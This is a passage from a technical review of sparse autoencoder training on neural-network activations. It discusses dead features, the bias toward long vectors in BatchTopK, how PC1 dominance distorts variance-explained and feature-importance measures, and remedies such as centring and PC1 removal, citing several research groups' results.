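The ReLU formula also overestimates how many features die in some layers, because it assumes that signals are normally distributed. In layer 29 of ESM3, the strongest signals reached about 8 standard deviations, compared with the 4.3 expected under a normal distribution. These signals are strong enough to activate some features that the formula counts as dead.

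Bird-MAE, a model of birdsong recordings, shows the same pattern, though nobody chose it to test the theory. OSU NLP Group's *Debugging Bird-MAE Activations* reports that about 80% of the features in a TopK SAE were dead from the start of training. One of the 1,024 coordinates lay between roughly 2,550 and 4,625 on every token, while the others mostly stayed within 10 of zero. The first MLP wrote the large value, and no later layer removed it. Recording activations after the next normalization step, whose learned weight for that coordinate is close to zero, let training proceed normally.

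### Slow revival through the bias

Training could in principle move the SAE's bias $b$ to the mean and cancel the shift. Stevens gives this as a reason not to subtract the mean beforehand. Simon and colleagues found that this advice holds when $\gamma$ is small but not when it is large.

They tracked dead features through training on artificial data. A dead feature's encoder weights receive no gradient, so it can revive only when something else changes. Dead-by-TopK features, which score above zero but below the top $k$, can revive when the active features change. The active features first learn to reconstruct the mean, and then their activations shrink, which lowers the score other features need to reach the top $k$. At $\gamma = 20$, most dead-by-TopK features revived this way within about 200,000 steps, even with the bias frozen.

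Features with permanently negative scores need the bias to move. With the bias frozen, none of them ever revived. With the bias free to learn, the speed depended on $\gamma$:

| Outlier severity $\gamma$ | How much of the mean the bias had learned |
|---|---|
| 5 or less | about 99% after 200,000 steps |
| about 20 | about 90% after 2 million steps |
| 30 or more | 50–70% after 2 million steps |

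At the highest severities, 75–90% of features were still dead after 2 million steps.

The bias learns slowly for two reasons. First, the gradient on an encoder weight includes the input value as a factor, so a large coordinate produces large updates to the features, while the bias gets no such boost. Second, once the features have learned to rebuild the mean, little error remains to push the bias in any consistent direction. At $\gamma = 20$, when Simon and colleagues froze every feature, the bias reached 99% of the mean in about 120,000 steps. When the features learned alongside it, the bias reached only 87% after a million steps.

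$\gamma$ therefore determines how many features start out dead, while the absolute size of the mean determines how long they stay dead. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a $\gamma$ of about 15 and start with about 98% of features dead, but the mean vector's length is about 80,000 in AlphaFold3 and 500 in the ESM3 layer. After the same amount of training, 98% of features were still dead in AlphaFold3, compared with 83% in the ESM3 layer.

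The auxiliary loss that Gao and colleagues introduced to revive dead features doesn't speed up the bias. It applies a ReLU to the scores first, so a feature with a negative score gets no gradient from it either. It helps indirectly, by preventing new deaths. When the leading features shrink and the selection threshold falls, some active features drop below zero and die. At $\gamma = 20$ there was one such death for every two revivals, and at 30 there were about as many deaths as revivals. At moderate severity, the auxiliary loss keeps these borderline features above zero, which can make the difference between full recovery and permanent loss. Above about $\gamma = 25$ it no longer prevents the new deaths, and most dead features at that severity have been dead from the start.

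### Centring as a test of the cause

If the offset causes features to die, removing it should prevent this. Simon and colleagues set the SAE's starting bias to the centre of the activations, which makes the shift zero for every feature. The differences between tokens stay the same, so any improvement must come from removing the offset. At the start of training, with no auxiliary loss, dead features fell from 83% to near zero in ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% in AlphaFold3. In the middle layer of ESM3, where $\gamma$ is about 8, about 75% of features were dead at the end of training in an ordinary SAE and about 25% in one trained with the auxiliary loss, while the centred SAE stayed near zero. The centred dictionaries also matched more known biological concepts.

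The offset also harms SAEs that use other sparsity rules. Centring reduced dead features from 63% to none in a JumpReLU SAE on the vision model DINOv2-L. It also eliminated dead JumpReLU features in AlphaFold3, but only because the SAE failed to stay sparse, with more than 640 features active per token against a target of 64.

The definition of "centre" matters when a few tokens have very long vectors. In layer 16 of ModernBERT, a language model that reads text in both directions, 55% of features were dead at the start without centring. Subtracting the mean raised this to 89%, because a few extreme tokens had pulled the mean away from most tokens, so subtracting it gave the typical token a new offset. Subtracting the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors, reduced the figure to zero. Extreme tokens hardly raise $\gamma$ themselves, but they can still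 make subtracting the mean counterproductive.

Centring left most features dead in Evo1, a genomic model. The dead share was 96% at the start and 73% after centring. Four of the model's 4,096 principal components hold 99% of the variance. If a random feature lines up with one of those components, its scores vary widely and it regularly outranks features that don't line up. When Simon and colleagues gradually evened out the variance across components, the dead share fell steadily and reached zero well before the variances were equal. Dominant directions can therefore crowd out other features without a constant offset, which suggests that a low $\gamma$ alone doesn't show that a layer is free of the problem.

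The constant-offset account is among the best-supported mechanisms in this field, with a derivation, a prediction across hundreds of layers and an intervention that removes the effect. It gives less reason for concern when auditing a language model, because Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead features on every language model they tried. For language models, the argument depends more on long vectors.

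### Long vectors under BatchTopK

Because the score scales with token length, BatchTopK can keep activations from a long token over those from a shorter, better-matched one. Suppose a batch has two tokens and $k = 1$, so that BatchTopK keeps two activations in total, and all encoder rows have length 1. Token A has length 10 and a cosine of 0.7 with one feature, for a score of 7. Token B has length 100 and cosines of 0.12 and 0.10 with two other features, for scores of 12 and 10. BatchTopK keeps both of token B's activations, and the SAE sets the well-matched feature on token A to zero.

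The bias toward long tokens persists after training, when a fixed threshold replaces the ranking. A feature then fires when its cosine with the token exceeds the threshold divided by the token's length. With a threshold of 5, the cosine must exceed 0.5 for a token of length 10, but only has to exceed 0.05 for a token of length 100.

Differences of this size are common in language models. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) reports that the longest vector in the data for its dictionaries is about 15 times the median length, and its method caps lengths at about the 95th percentile before training. At 15 times the median length, a cosine of 0.04 gives the same score as a cosine of 0.6 at the median length. On tokens with massive activations, the ratio to the median length can reach the thousands.

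This would be harmless if longer activation vectors meant that tokens carried more content. Naihin and Stambler tested whether length affects the model's predictions by swapping either the directions or the lengths of the activation vectors in 500 random pairs of tokens in Qwen3-8B. They measured the change in predictions with KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Swapping directions changed the predictions 219 times as much as swapping lengths in the comparison they highlight, and between 87 and 2,560 times as much across the three layers they tried.

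The size of this ratio depends heavily on the test. Two random tokens often have similar lengths, so swapping their lengths is probably a small change. Naihin and Stambler also compared replacing the direction with a random one to multiplying the length by factors from 0.5 to 5. Direction mattered 2.2 times as much as length at layer 9, 3.5 times at layer 18 and 11.6 times at layer 27. Length has some effect because later layers add their outputs to the stream, and an addition of a given size turns a short vector more than a long one. This has less effect near the end of the network, where few layers remain. Direction mattered more than length in every version of the test, as the argument requires.

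### Replacing the inner product with a cosine

To find out what the length in the score does to a dictionary, Naihin and Stambler replaced it with an adjustable power of the length:

$$\text{score}_i(x) = e^{\beta}\,\|x - b\|^{q}\,\cos(w_i, x - b) + c_i$$

When $q = 1$, the score is the ordinary inner product, apart from a constant scale $e^\beta$ and the length of the encoder row. When $q = 0$, only the cosine counts. Training sets both $\beta$ and $q$. Fixing the score at the bare cosine doesn't work, because the decoder can't rebuild long vectors from activations of at most 1, and 97% of features died in a test of this setup.

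They trained ordinary and cosine-scored SAEs on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B with BatchTopK, 65,536 features and 500 million tokens. Both SAEs reconstructed the activations equally well, with an FVU of about 0.23, and the auxiliary loss kept nearly all their features alive. Single features in the cosine-scored SAE predicted labelled concepts better. The learned exponent on activation norm settled at about 0.26, so at the same cosine, a token with ten times the norm gets a score 1.8 times as high, compared with ten times as high under ordinary scoring. When each feature had its own exponent, the average was 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5.

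Naihin and Stambler take this as evidence that training itself favors direction over length. The evidence is weaker than it looks because every exponent started at zero, and they left tests of other starting values to future work. The average exponent at layer 27 was also still rising, from about 0.01 after 5 million tokens to 0.11 after 50 million and 0.36 after 500 million.

Comparing the ordinary SAE with the cosine-scored SAE is more informative. Naihin and Stambler counted two features as matched if they pointed in similar directions and fired on similar tokens. Of the ordinary SAE's 64,450 live features, 55,789 had no match in the cosine-scored SAE. The quarter of tokens with the longest vectors accounted for 86% of these unmatched features' activations, compared with 57% for the unmatched features of the cosine-scored SAE. If length made no difference, the share would be 25%.

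The ordinary SAE's unmatched features fired on vectors with an average length of 9,689, about 48 times the average token's length. An average that high means many of these firings were on extreme tokens, not just on the longer half of ordinary ones. Extreme tokens have nearly the same vector whatever the text, so a feature that fires on them has little content to respond to.

Lacking a counterpart doesn't reliably show that a feature is a length detector, though. SAEs that differ only in their random start also have many unmatched features, and Delisle and Tan found that such SAEs use different features to rebuild the dominant direction that extreme tokens produce. Unmatched features might therefore also cluster on long tokens when two ordinary SAEs are compared, and Naihin and Stambler don't report that baseline. A language model could also describe about a fifth of the features in each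 dictionary well enough to predict when they would fire, which would be surprising if one dictionary consisted mostly of features that ignore content. Naihin and Stambler acknowledge that the unmatched features may carry information related to length that their tests didn't cover. The gap between 86% and 57% is good evidence that the ordinary score shifts activity toward long tokens, but it doesn't show that 55,789 features are wasted.

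The ordinary SAE also reconstructed tokens with long vectors badly. On the longest quarter, its reconstructions were on average 9.5 times as long as the original vectors, and its FVU was about 185. Always returning the group's average would score 1. The cosine-scored SAEs had FVUs of 0.67 and 0.75 on the same tokens. A separately trained public SAE had an FVU of 137, so the failure is not limited to one training run.

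The exact size of this failure is doubtful. If a quarter of all tokens had an FVU of 185 while the whole sample had 0.23, the variance within that quarter would have to be under 0.5% of the overall variance. Naihin and Stambler do say it is comparatively small. But these tokens have the longest vectors in the sample, so they would have to form an extremely tight cluster, and an SAE that overshoots their length ninefold would then have an overall FVU higher than 0.23. The two figures probably don't measure error in the same way over the same tokens.

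### Gradients as a rival explanation

Long tokens could also distort a dictionary through training rather than selection. With an inner-product score, the gradient on an encoder row is proportional to the input, so longer tokens have more influence on the weight updates. Naihin and Stambler found that, for a typical feature in the ordinary SAE, the gradient from the longest quarter of tokens was 1.6 to 2.0 times that from the shortest quarter. With cosine scoring, the two gradients were about equal.

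They then kept the ordinary score but divided each token's error in the loss by the token's length or its square, so that long tokens counted less. If unequal gradients were the cause, this should have made the ordinary SAE nearly as good as the cosine-scored one at predicting labelled concepts. The reweighting closed only 2–7% of the gap. The reweighted SAE still computed inflated scores on long tokens, and BatchTopK still selected them.

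A larger dictionary didn't help either. At layer 27, in runs without the auxiliary loss, expanding an ordinary SAE's dictionary from about 16,000 to 49,000 features raised the share of dead features from 77% to 89%. In a cosine-scored SAE with 16,000 features, 28% were dead.

### Selection within a single token

Ranking each token's features separately should solve most of the problem, because length doesn't affect the ranking within a single token. In the two-token example, per-token TopK with $k = 1$ would keep the well-matched feature on token A and one feature on token B. If Naihin and Stambler are right about BatchTopK, cosine scoring should lose most of its benefit under per-token TopK.

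In a test on 50 million tokens, the cosine score's lead in single-feature accuracy fell from 12 percentage points under BatchTopK to between 5 and 7 under per-token TopK. This drop is uncertain, because two other BatchTopK comparisons with the same layer, dictionary size and training length gave leads of about 7 and 8.5 points. Under AbsTopK, which also ranks each token's scores separately but keeps those furthest from zero in either direction, the lead was 12 to 14 points.

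Naihin and Stambler trace part of the remainder to encoder rows of unequal length. A feature with a long row scores high on most tokens, so it takes a place in the top $k$ and leaves other features without a gradient. Under per-token TopK, 92% of the ordinary SAE's features were dead despite the auxiliary loss. Fixing all rows at length 1 reduced this to 80%, and under AbsTopK the same change reduced it from 92% to zero. Features are being crowded out here, but the cause is large values in the SAE's own weights, so the result isn't evidence that extreme activations in the language model crowd features out.

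But the revived features were no better at predicting labelled concepts, and accuracy fell slightly under both rules. Naihin and Stambler conclude that token length must account for the rest of the gap. Since length cancels from the ranking, it would have to act in some other way. The offsets $c_i$ don't grow with token length, so they influence the ranking more on short tokens than on long ones. Long tokens also produce larger errors and so have more influence on training, although the reweighting experiment suggests that this matters little, at least under BatchTopK. Even when the SAE selects the right feature, its activation rises and falls with token length, so a simple classifier that applies one cutoff to all tokens will be less accurate.

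Another of their experiments fits the last explanation. They took trained BatchTopK dictionaries and swapped inner-product and cosine scores without changing any weights. An ordinary dictionary reached 76.3% accuracy with cosine scores, close to the 76.6% of a dictionary trained on them. The cosine-trained dictionary fell to 69.8% with inner products, close to the ordinary dictionary's 69.4%. Reconstruction got worse in both cases, with FVU rising from about 0.29 to about 0.40, so switching scores after training doesn't produce a usable SAE.

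This result seems to conflict with the claim that ordinary SAEs never learn the missing content features. At least after 50 million tokens, the ordinary dictionary seems to have contained the useful directions, but the ordinary score did not pick them out. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) describes a similar loss under TopK, when close competitors outrank a feature even though evidence for it is still present.

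### Models with LayerNorm

The argument about long vectors depends on the language model discarding a vector's length before using it. Qwen and Gemma models do this with RMSNorm, which divides each vector by its length. Older models such as Pythia and Falcon use LayerNorm, which first subtracts the average of the vector's coordinates. Naihin and Stambler found that the case for cosine scoring is weaker in the deep layers of these models.

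Their test removes a feature's direction from the activations, measures how much the predictions change on each token, and checks whether the cosine or the inner product tracks that change more closely. In Pythia-2.8B, the cosine tracked it more closely for nearly all features at layer 8 but for only 40% at layer 24. In Qwen3-8B, that share rose from 44% at layer 9 to 78% at layer 27. Among tokens with activation vectors of similar length, the share in Qwen3-8B was only 40–70%, so much of the cosine's advantage there comes from comparing tokens with short vectors to tokens with long ones.

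Naihin and Stambler suggest, but haven't tested, that subtracting the average preserves some information related to length. This can't be the whole explanation, because LayerNorm, like RMSNorm, gives the same output when every coordinate of a vector doubles. They also trained the Pythia and Falcon dictionaries on only 5 million tokens, a hundredth of the data used for the main Qwen result, so the difference between the two kinds of model may partly reflect shorter training.

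## View two: one dominant direction hides what the dictionary leaves out

Delisle and Tan argue that standard measurements often fail to reveal crowding out when a single direction holds most of the variance. Their SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the activation variance, yet left 33.0% of the variance outside that direction (PC1) unexplained. They also ranked each SAE's features by importance to the language model. In Qwen, 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart when they retrained from a different random start. On this view, extreme values do the most damage to the scores and rankings that researchers use to judge a dictionary.

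### How PC1 dominates the score

Let $v_1$ be the direction of PC1, with length 1. The reconstruction error $x - \hat{x}$ has a part along $v_1$ and a part at right angles to it. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared lengths of these parts add up to the squared length of the whole error. The activation's deviation from the mean splits in the same way, so

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

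Here $w_1$ is the PC1 share, and $\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}}$ is the fraction of the variance along PC1 that the SAE fails to rebuild. The content error, $\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}$, is the same fraction for all other directions together. Training lowers squared error, so an SAE learns the largest source of it almost perfectly. In the SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained, PC1 contributed less than 0.3% of the total error. Ignoring that contribution leaves

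$$\frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}}{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}}} \approx \frac{1}{1 - w_1}$$

The measured ratio was within 0.2% of this factor in all nine models they checked.

In GPT-2, $w_1$ is about 0.97, so the content error is about 33 times the reported FVU. On the test text, $w_1$ was slightly lower, which gave a factor of 31.7. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the factor was about 890.

| Model | PC1 share | Total variance explained | Content error | Factor |
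|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.89% | 99.96% | 33.0% | 892 |
| GPT-2 | 96.85% | 99.56% | 14.1% | 31.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.74% | 99.17% | 25.5% | 30.6 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.21% | 99.14% | 22.7% | 26.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 95.3% | 20.8% | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.3% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

The Qwen SAE has the best total score in the table but the worst content error. An SAE that rebuilt PC1 perfectly and returned the average for everything else would explain 99.89% of Qwen's variance, so everything the SAE learns about the text has to show up in the remaining 0.11 percentage points. Two Qwen dictionaries that scored 99.93% and 99.96% would differ by only 0.03 percentage points, but the first would miss about 62% of the content variance and the second about 36%. A concept that accounts for 0.01% of Qwen's total variance would make up about 9% of the variance outside PC1.

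The total score also depends on how often long vectors occur in the test text. Delisle and Tan tested a public SAE for Pythia-160M on passages of 128 tokens and of 2,049 tokens, where first tokens are much rarer. Its FVU rose from 0.024 to 0.119 on the longer passages, although its content error hardly changed, going from 0.194 to 0.178. Averaging a score over different groups of tokens can also hide poor results in one group. Naihin and Stambler found a good overall FVU but very poor reconstruction of the longest vectors.

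Calling everything outside PC1 "content" is a reasonable simplification. In Pythia-1.4B, the PC1 value had a correlation above 0.999 with the length of the activation vector, so it carries little information beyond length.

### Many ways to rebuild one direction

An SAE can rebuild PC1 accurately with many different sets of features. Suppose a token's component along PC1 is 100, and let $u$ be any direction at right angles to $v_1$. Take two features that point 60° to either side of PC1:

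$$d_+ = 0.5\,v_1 + 0.87\,u, \qquad d_- = 0.5\,v_1 - 0.87\,u$$

If both features have an activation of 100, their $u$ components cancel and the sum is exactly $100\,v_1$. One feature pointing along PC1 with an activation of 100 gives the same result. TopK doesn't penalise the size of activations, so both solutions have zero loss as long as $k$ is large enough to include both features.

There are infinitely many such solutions, because $u$ can be any direction at right angles to PC1 and the angle can vary too. Two training runs could settle on pairs with different $u$ directions. If those directions were at right angles to each other, no feature in one pair would have a cosine above 0.25 with any feature in the other.

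If a researcher deletes $d_+$ to test its importance, the reconstruction becomes $50\,v_1 - 87\,u$. It loses half of the PC1 component and gains a large component in a direction unrelated to the token. The squared error is 10,000, the same as for deleting both features. With features at 80° to PC1, deleting one would cause about eight times as much squared error as deleting both. Each feature therefore looks very important on its own, even though a single feature aligned with PC1 could replace the pair.

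Delisle and Tan proved that infinitely many solutions exist for an activation that consists only of PC1. Real activations contain other things, which leaves less freedom in choosing a solution. In eight models, they retrained only the group of features most involved with PC1, from 40 random starts in total. None came within 1% of the original group's error after the same amount of extra training.

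But the cancellation does occur in real dictionaries. It was measured as the sum of the squared lengths of these features' contributions outside PC1, divided by the squared length of their combined contribution. Without cancellation this ratio would be about 1, and random groups of features gave 0.89 to 0.99. For the PC1 group, it ranged from 1.9 in Gemma-2-9B to 457 in Qwen.

### The most important features are the least reproducible

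Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs with 64 active features per token on the middle layer of ten models. They used 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text and up to five random starts per model. They measured a feature's importance by setting it to zero in the reconstruction and recording how much the language model's loss rose. They counted a feature as recurring in another run if the cosine similarity between its decoder direction and that of some feature in the other run was at least 0.7.

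The table shows what percentage of features recurred, with the models in order of PC1 share. The last two columns show the effect of two remedies that Delisle and Tan tested.

| Model | Whole dictionary | Top 50 | Top 50 without PC1-aligned features | Top 50 after PC1 removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.8 | 6.0 | 95.0 | 99.5 |
| GPT-2 | 46.6 | 5.5 | 77.5 | 73.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2 | 39.5 | 90.5 | 94.5 |
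| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9 | 6.0 | 90.0 | 92.0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 62.4 | 4.0 | 96.0 | 95.5 |
| Pythia-160M | 49.0 | 13.0 | 87.0 | 83.0 |
| Pythia-70M | 47.0 | 47.5 | 81.5 | 81.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.1 | 87.0 | 96.0 | 93.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.1 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 94.5 |

In GPT-2, only about 3 of the 50 most important features recurred, compared with about 23 of 50 features chosen at random. The gap was smaller in Llama-3.1-70B, the tenth model, where 38% of the top 50 recurred, compared with 56% of the whole dictionary. The problem is confined to the very top of the ranking. Among GPT-2's 300 most important features, 60% recurred, a higher rate than in its whole dictionary.

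A feature's alignment with PC1 explains most of this. Delisle and Tan measured alignment as the squared cosine between the feature's direction and PC1. Features with an alignment below 0.01 recurred at the normal rate, and the few above 0.6 recurred in every run. Each dictionary had 38 to 106 partly aligned features between these two thresholds, about 1% of the total, and at most 2.6% of these features recurred. The partly aligned features filled most of the top 50 in the worst-affected models.

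The two Gemma models are the exception, and they also have the lowest PC1 shares. Their SAEs may find the aligned solution more easily. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) examined public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and found a pair of features with opposite directions that together rebuilt most of PC1. Changing the dictionary size or the sparsity neither removed such features nor added many more. But an aligned feature alone doesn't prevent the problem, because GPT-2's SAEs typically contained one too.

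To find out why deleting the top features does so much damage, Delisle and Tan split each feature's contribution into a part along PC1 and a part outside it, then deleted each part separately, one feature at a time. Summed over GPT-2's top 50 features, deleting the whole feature raised the loss by 4.83. Deleting only the part outside PC1 raised it by 4.71, compared with 0.06 for the part along PC1. In Qwen and two of the Pythia models, the parts outside PC1 likewise accounted for at least 88% of the damage.

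In Qwen, the loss increases from deleting the 50 outside parts separately added up to 5.07, but deleting them all together raised the loss by only 1.98. If the parts carried real content that the model depends on, deleting them together should do at least roughly as much damage as the separate deletions combined. It does less because the parts cancel one another, so deleting them together leaves much less unbalanced.

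Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and called a feature stable if it recurred in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%. They then deleted random samples of each kind, with four times as many unstable features because these fire less often. Deleting the unstable features still did much less harm to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions.

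The two results are compatible. About 10% of the 16,384 features in these SAEs, or roughly 1,600, were unstable. Delisle and Tan found about 65 partly aligned features in their own GPT-2 dictionaries, even after doubling the dictionary size. A random sample of 1,600 unstable features would contain few partly aligned ones. Gerasimov and colleagues also normalized the activations before training, which would have weakened PC1 if they normalized each coordinate separately. Most unstable features are probably unimportant, but deleting a few dozen of them does great damage.

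Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features from different runs covered much the same region of activation space, even though the individual directions differed. So a second dictionary with no counterpart to a feature may still represent the same content using different directions.

The effect depends partly on how researchers measure importance. Setting a feature to zero on a token where it always fires produces an activation the model never encounters. When Delisle and Tan instead replaced each positive activation with another positive value from the same feature, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 features recurred. The figure was 52% for Qwen and 27.5% for Pythia-1.4B, so this gentler test is not enough for those models. In GPT-2, leaving the first token of each passage out of the ranking raised recurrence from 5.5% to 70% without retraining. This approach is less promising for Qwen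 and most of the Pythia models, where PC1 stays dominant without the first token.

### Testing the cause with a penalty on activation size

If the top features vary because TopK ignores activation size, penalising size should make the same ones recur. In the example with 60° angles, the aligned feature needs a total activation of 100 and the pair needs 200, so the L1 penalty is twice as large for the pair.

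Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to TopK on GPT-2 and changed nothing else. As they raised its strength from 0 to 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3, the share of top-50 features that recurred rose from 6.4% to 14.8%, 52.1% and 94.9%. The average number of active features fell only from 64.0 to 63.5, and the content error stayed at about 13.9%. This is strong evidence for the cause, because reproducibility rose sharply while sparsity and accuracy hardly changed.

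However, the penalty didn't produce the single aligned feature expected from the simple example. Features with an alignment between 0.01 and 0.3 rose from 65 to about 1,300 per dictionary and still made up 73% of the top 50, but they now matched across runs, including in their components outside PC1. The penalty seems to have removed the arbitrary choice between solutions without separating PC1 from everything else.

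Results from other sparsity rules fit the same explanation. The table gives the percentage of the top 50 that recurred under each rule. For this comparison, Delisle and Tan ranked only the 1,500 most active features, so some TopK figures differ from those above.

| Model | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6 | 33 | 32 | 47 | 97 |
| GPT-2 | 5.5 | 17.5 | 11.5 | 11 | 100 |
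| Llama-3.1-8B | 56 | 62 | 61 | 99 | 97 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 10 | 14 | 12 | 86 | 98.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90 | 90 | 75 | 63 | 95 |

ReLU with L1 is the only rule that penalises the activations used to rebuild the vector, and the only one that gave high figures in every model. The Gated SAE, which penalises only the detection of features, gave widely varying results. On Pythia-6.9B, a slightly stronger gate penalty raised the figure from 15% to 77%.

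Delisle and Tan also added a penalty on feature strength to the Gated SAE on GPT-2. The share of the top 50 that recurred was 89% when the penalty applied only to the parameters that set strength, but stayed at 10% when it applied only to the encoder weights used for both detection and strength.

In the GPT-2 experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues, going back to ReLU with L1 left almost no unstable features but explained less of the variance. It explained 83.3% with 62 active features per token, while TopK explained 89.2% with 64. Adding a small penalty to TopK seems to avoid most of that loss.

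### Removing PC1

The main remedy that Delisle and Tan propose takes PC1 out of the SAE's input. They subtract the mean $\mu$ from each activation and compute its PC1 value, $p = v_1 \cdot (x - \mu)$. They then train the SAE on what remains and add the PC1 part back to its output:

$$\hat{x} = \mu + p\,v_1 + \mathrm{SAE}\big(x - \mu - p\,v_1\big)$$

The language model still receives the large values it needs for its attention sinks, but the SAE no longer has to reconstruct them. In the seven models where the top 50 had been less reproducible than the dictionary as a whole, recurrence rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Replacing the model's activations with the reconstruction also raised the loss by less than before. The increase shrank by 44% in Qwen, from 0.115 to 0.065, and by between 0.6% and 11% in the other models.

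A simpler remedy is to keep the SAE unchanged and exclude from the importance ranking every feature with an alignment of at least 0.01. This excluded 0.7–3.9% of features and raised top-50 recurrence to at least 77.5% in every model, about as high as PC1 removal did. In GPT-2, the average damage from deleting a top-50 feature fell from 0.097 to 0.013, close to the 0.014 for an SAE trained without PC1. Most of the original top features' measured importance came from reconstructing PC1.

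A fixed cutoff works less well in narrow models, where ordinary features more often align with PC1 by chance. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, about 0.6% of random directions would exceed an alignment of 0.01, compared with the 2.3% of features that the rule excluded. In Pythia-70M, which has 512 dimensions, the rule excluded 3.9% of features, and chance could account for 2.4 percentage points of that. An auditor using this rule on a narrow model would therefore discard some ordinary content features. In models with 4,096 dimensions, alignments this strong almost never occur by chance.

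### How much content PC1 displaces

PC1 also takes up some of the 64 active features. Delisle and Tan counted how many of them had an alignment with PC1 of at least 0.01, on high-norm tokens and on all other tokens. They also measured the error outside PC1 before and after removing PC1.

| Model | High-norm tokens | Slots used by PC1-aligned features on those tokens | Slots used on other tokens | Fall in error outside PC1 on other tokens |
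|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.4% | 63.1 | 2.9 | 1.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.9% | 62.9 | 1.3 | 0.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 1.9% | 63.2 | 26.9 | 15% |

On high-norm tokens, PC1-aligned features fill nearly the whole budget, so a faint concept there would have almost no chance of being selected. But these tokens are few, and many carry little content. On ordinary tokens, PC1 hardly affects the budget in GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, but in Qwen, PC1-aligned features still take up about 42% of it.

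This explains why PC1 removal helped Qwen so much more than other models. Qwen's content error fell by 33.9%, from 33.0% to 21.8%. The next largest fall was 4.9%, for Llama-3.1-8B, and the error fell by only 0.8–2.2% in the other seven models for which Delisle and Tan report it. PC1 removal gives the SAE one extra number per token, so they also tested it with 63 active features instead of 64. Qwen kept 99% of its improvement and GPT-2 kept 75%.

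Even in Qwen, about two-thirds of the total reduction in error came from high-norm tokens. In GPT-2, removing PC1 only lowered the content error from 14.1% to 13.7%. In most models, PC1 hides a content error that would exist even without PC1.

Removing PC1 also did little to make the dictionary as a whole more reproducible. The share of all features that recurred changed by about four percentage points or less in every model in the recurrence table except Qwen, where it rose from 47.8% to 61.4%. The problem also doesn't affect every layer. At the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, PC1 holds only 11% of the variance, and 96% of the top 50 features recurred without any remedy. Delisle and Tan found a much smaller gap between total and content error in some public dictionaries, whose developers had normalized the activations first.

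### Unexplained variance and missing concepts

A content error of 33% doesn't mean that a third of the concepts are missing. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) analyzed the leftover error in public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. The analysis skipped the first 200 tokens of each passage, so high-norm first tokens didn't affect the results. A linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector, though the figure ranged from 15% to 72% between SAEs.

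In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied, the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, when the number of active features was fixed. The predictable part shrank, as expected if it contained features that larger dictionaries learn. When they trained new SAEs on each part separately, the SAEs trained on the unpredictable part reconstructed it less well and produced less interpretable features. Some of the unexplained variance therefore probably doesn't consist of concepts that a better dictionary of this type would find.

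A low content error wouldn't guarantee that the dictionary contains the concepts, either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and no outlier direction added. Some directions appeared much more often than others, as concepts do in real text. All four types of SAE they tested explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and the nested Matryoshka design recovered only 7–9%. Even with no PC1 to distort the score, an error of about 29% didn't show how many true features an SAE had found.

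## View three: standard preprocessing already removes the problem

Most people who train SAEs know about extreme activations and correct for them by subtracting an average, rescaling each vector or leaving out the tokens where the extreme values occur. These steps take little effort. On this view, the damage described so far comes mainly from skipping them. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs without dead features on every language model they tried. Delisle and Tan found that the content error was 892 times the total error in their own SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B, but a median of only 1.02 to 1.05 times in the three public collections of dictionaries they checked, for GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1.

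### Quantization remedies and their SAE counterparts

Nearly every quantization remedy has a counterpart in SAE training.

| Quantization remedy | SAE counterpart | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the outlier coordinates separately | PC1 removal | Yes, for one extra number per token |
| Shift each coordinate by a constant | Mean-centring | Yes, against constant offsets |
| Rescale each coordinate | Dividing by each coordinate's standard deviation, or whitening | Partly; whitening goes further |
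| Give each token its own scale | Scaling each input vector to a fixed length | Yes for length, not for direction |
| Rotate the vector | None | No |
| Treat sink tokens separately | Dropping first positions or extreme-norm tokens | Only if the extreme values sit on those tokens |
| Change pretraining | The same | Probably, but only for new models |

PC1 removal works like the mixed precision in *LLM.int8()*. Both take out the few large values, handle them exactly and add them back at the end. The SAE never receives the PC1 value, which would matter if that value carried content. Delisle and Tan tested whether it does by using a linear function of the activations to predict five simple quantities, such as how common the current token is and how uncertain the model's next-token prediction is. In Pythia-1.4B, the share of variance explained fell by at most 0.001 for each quantity when PC1 was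 removed.

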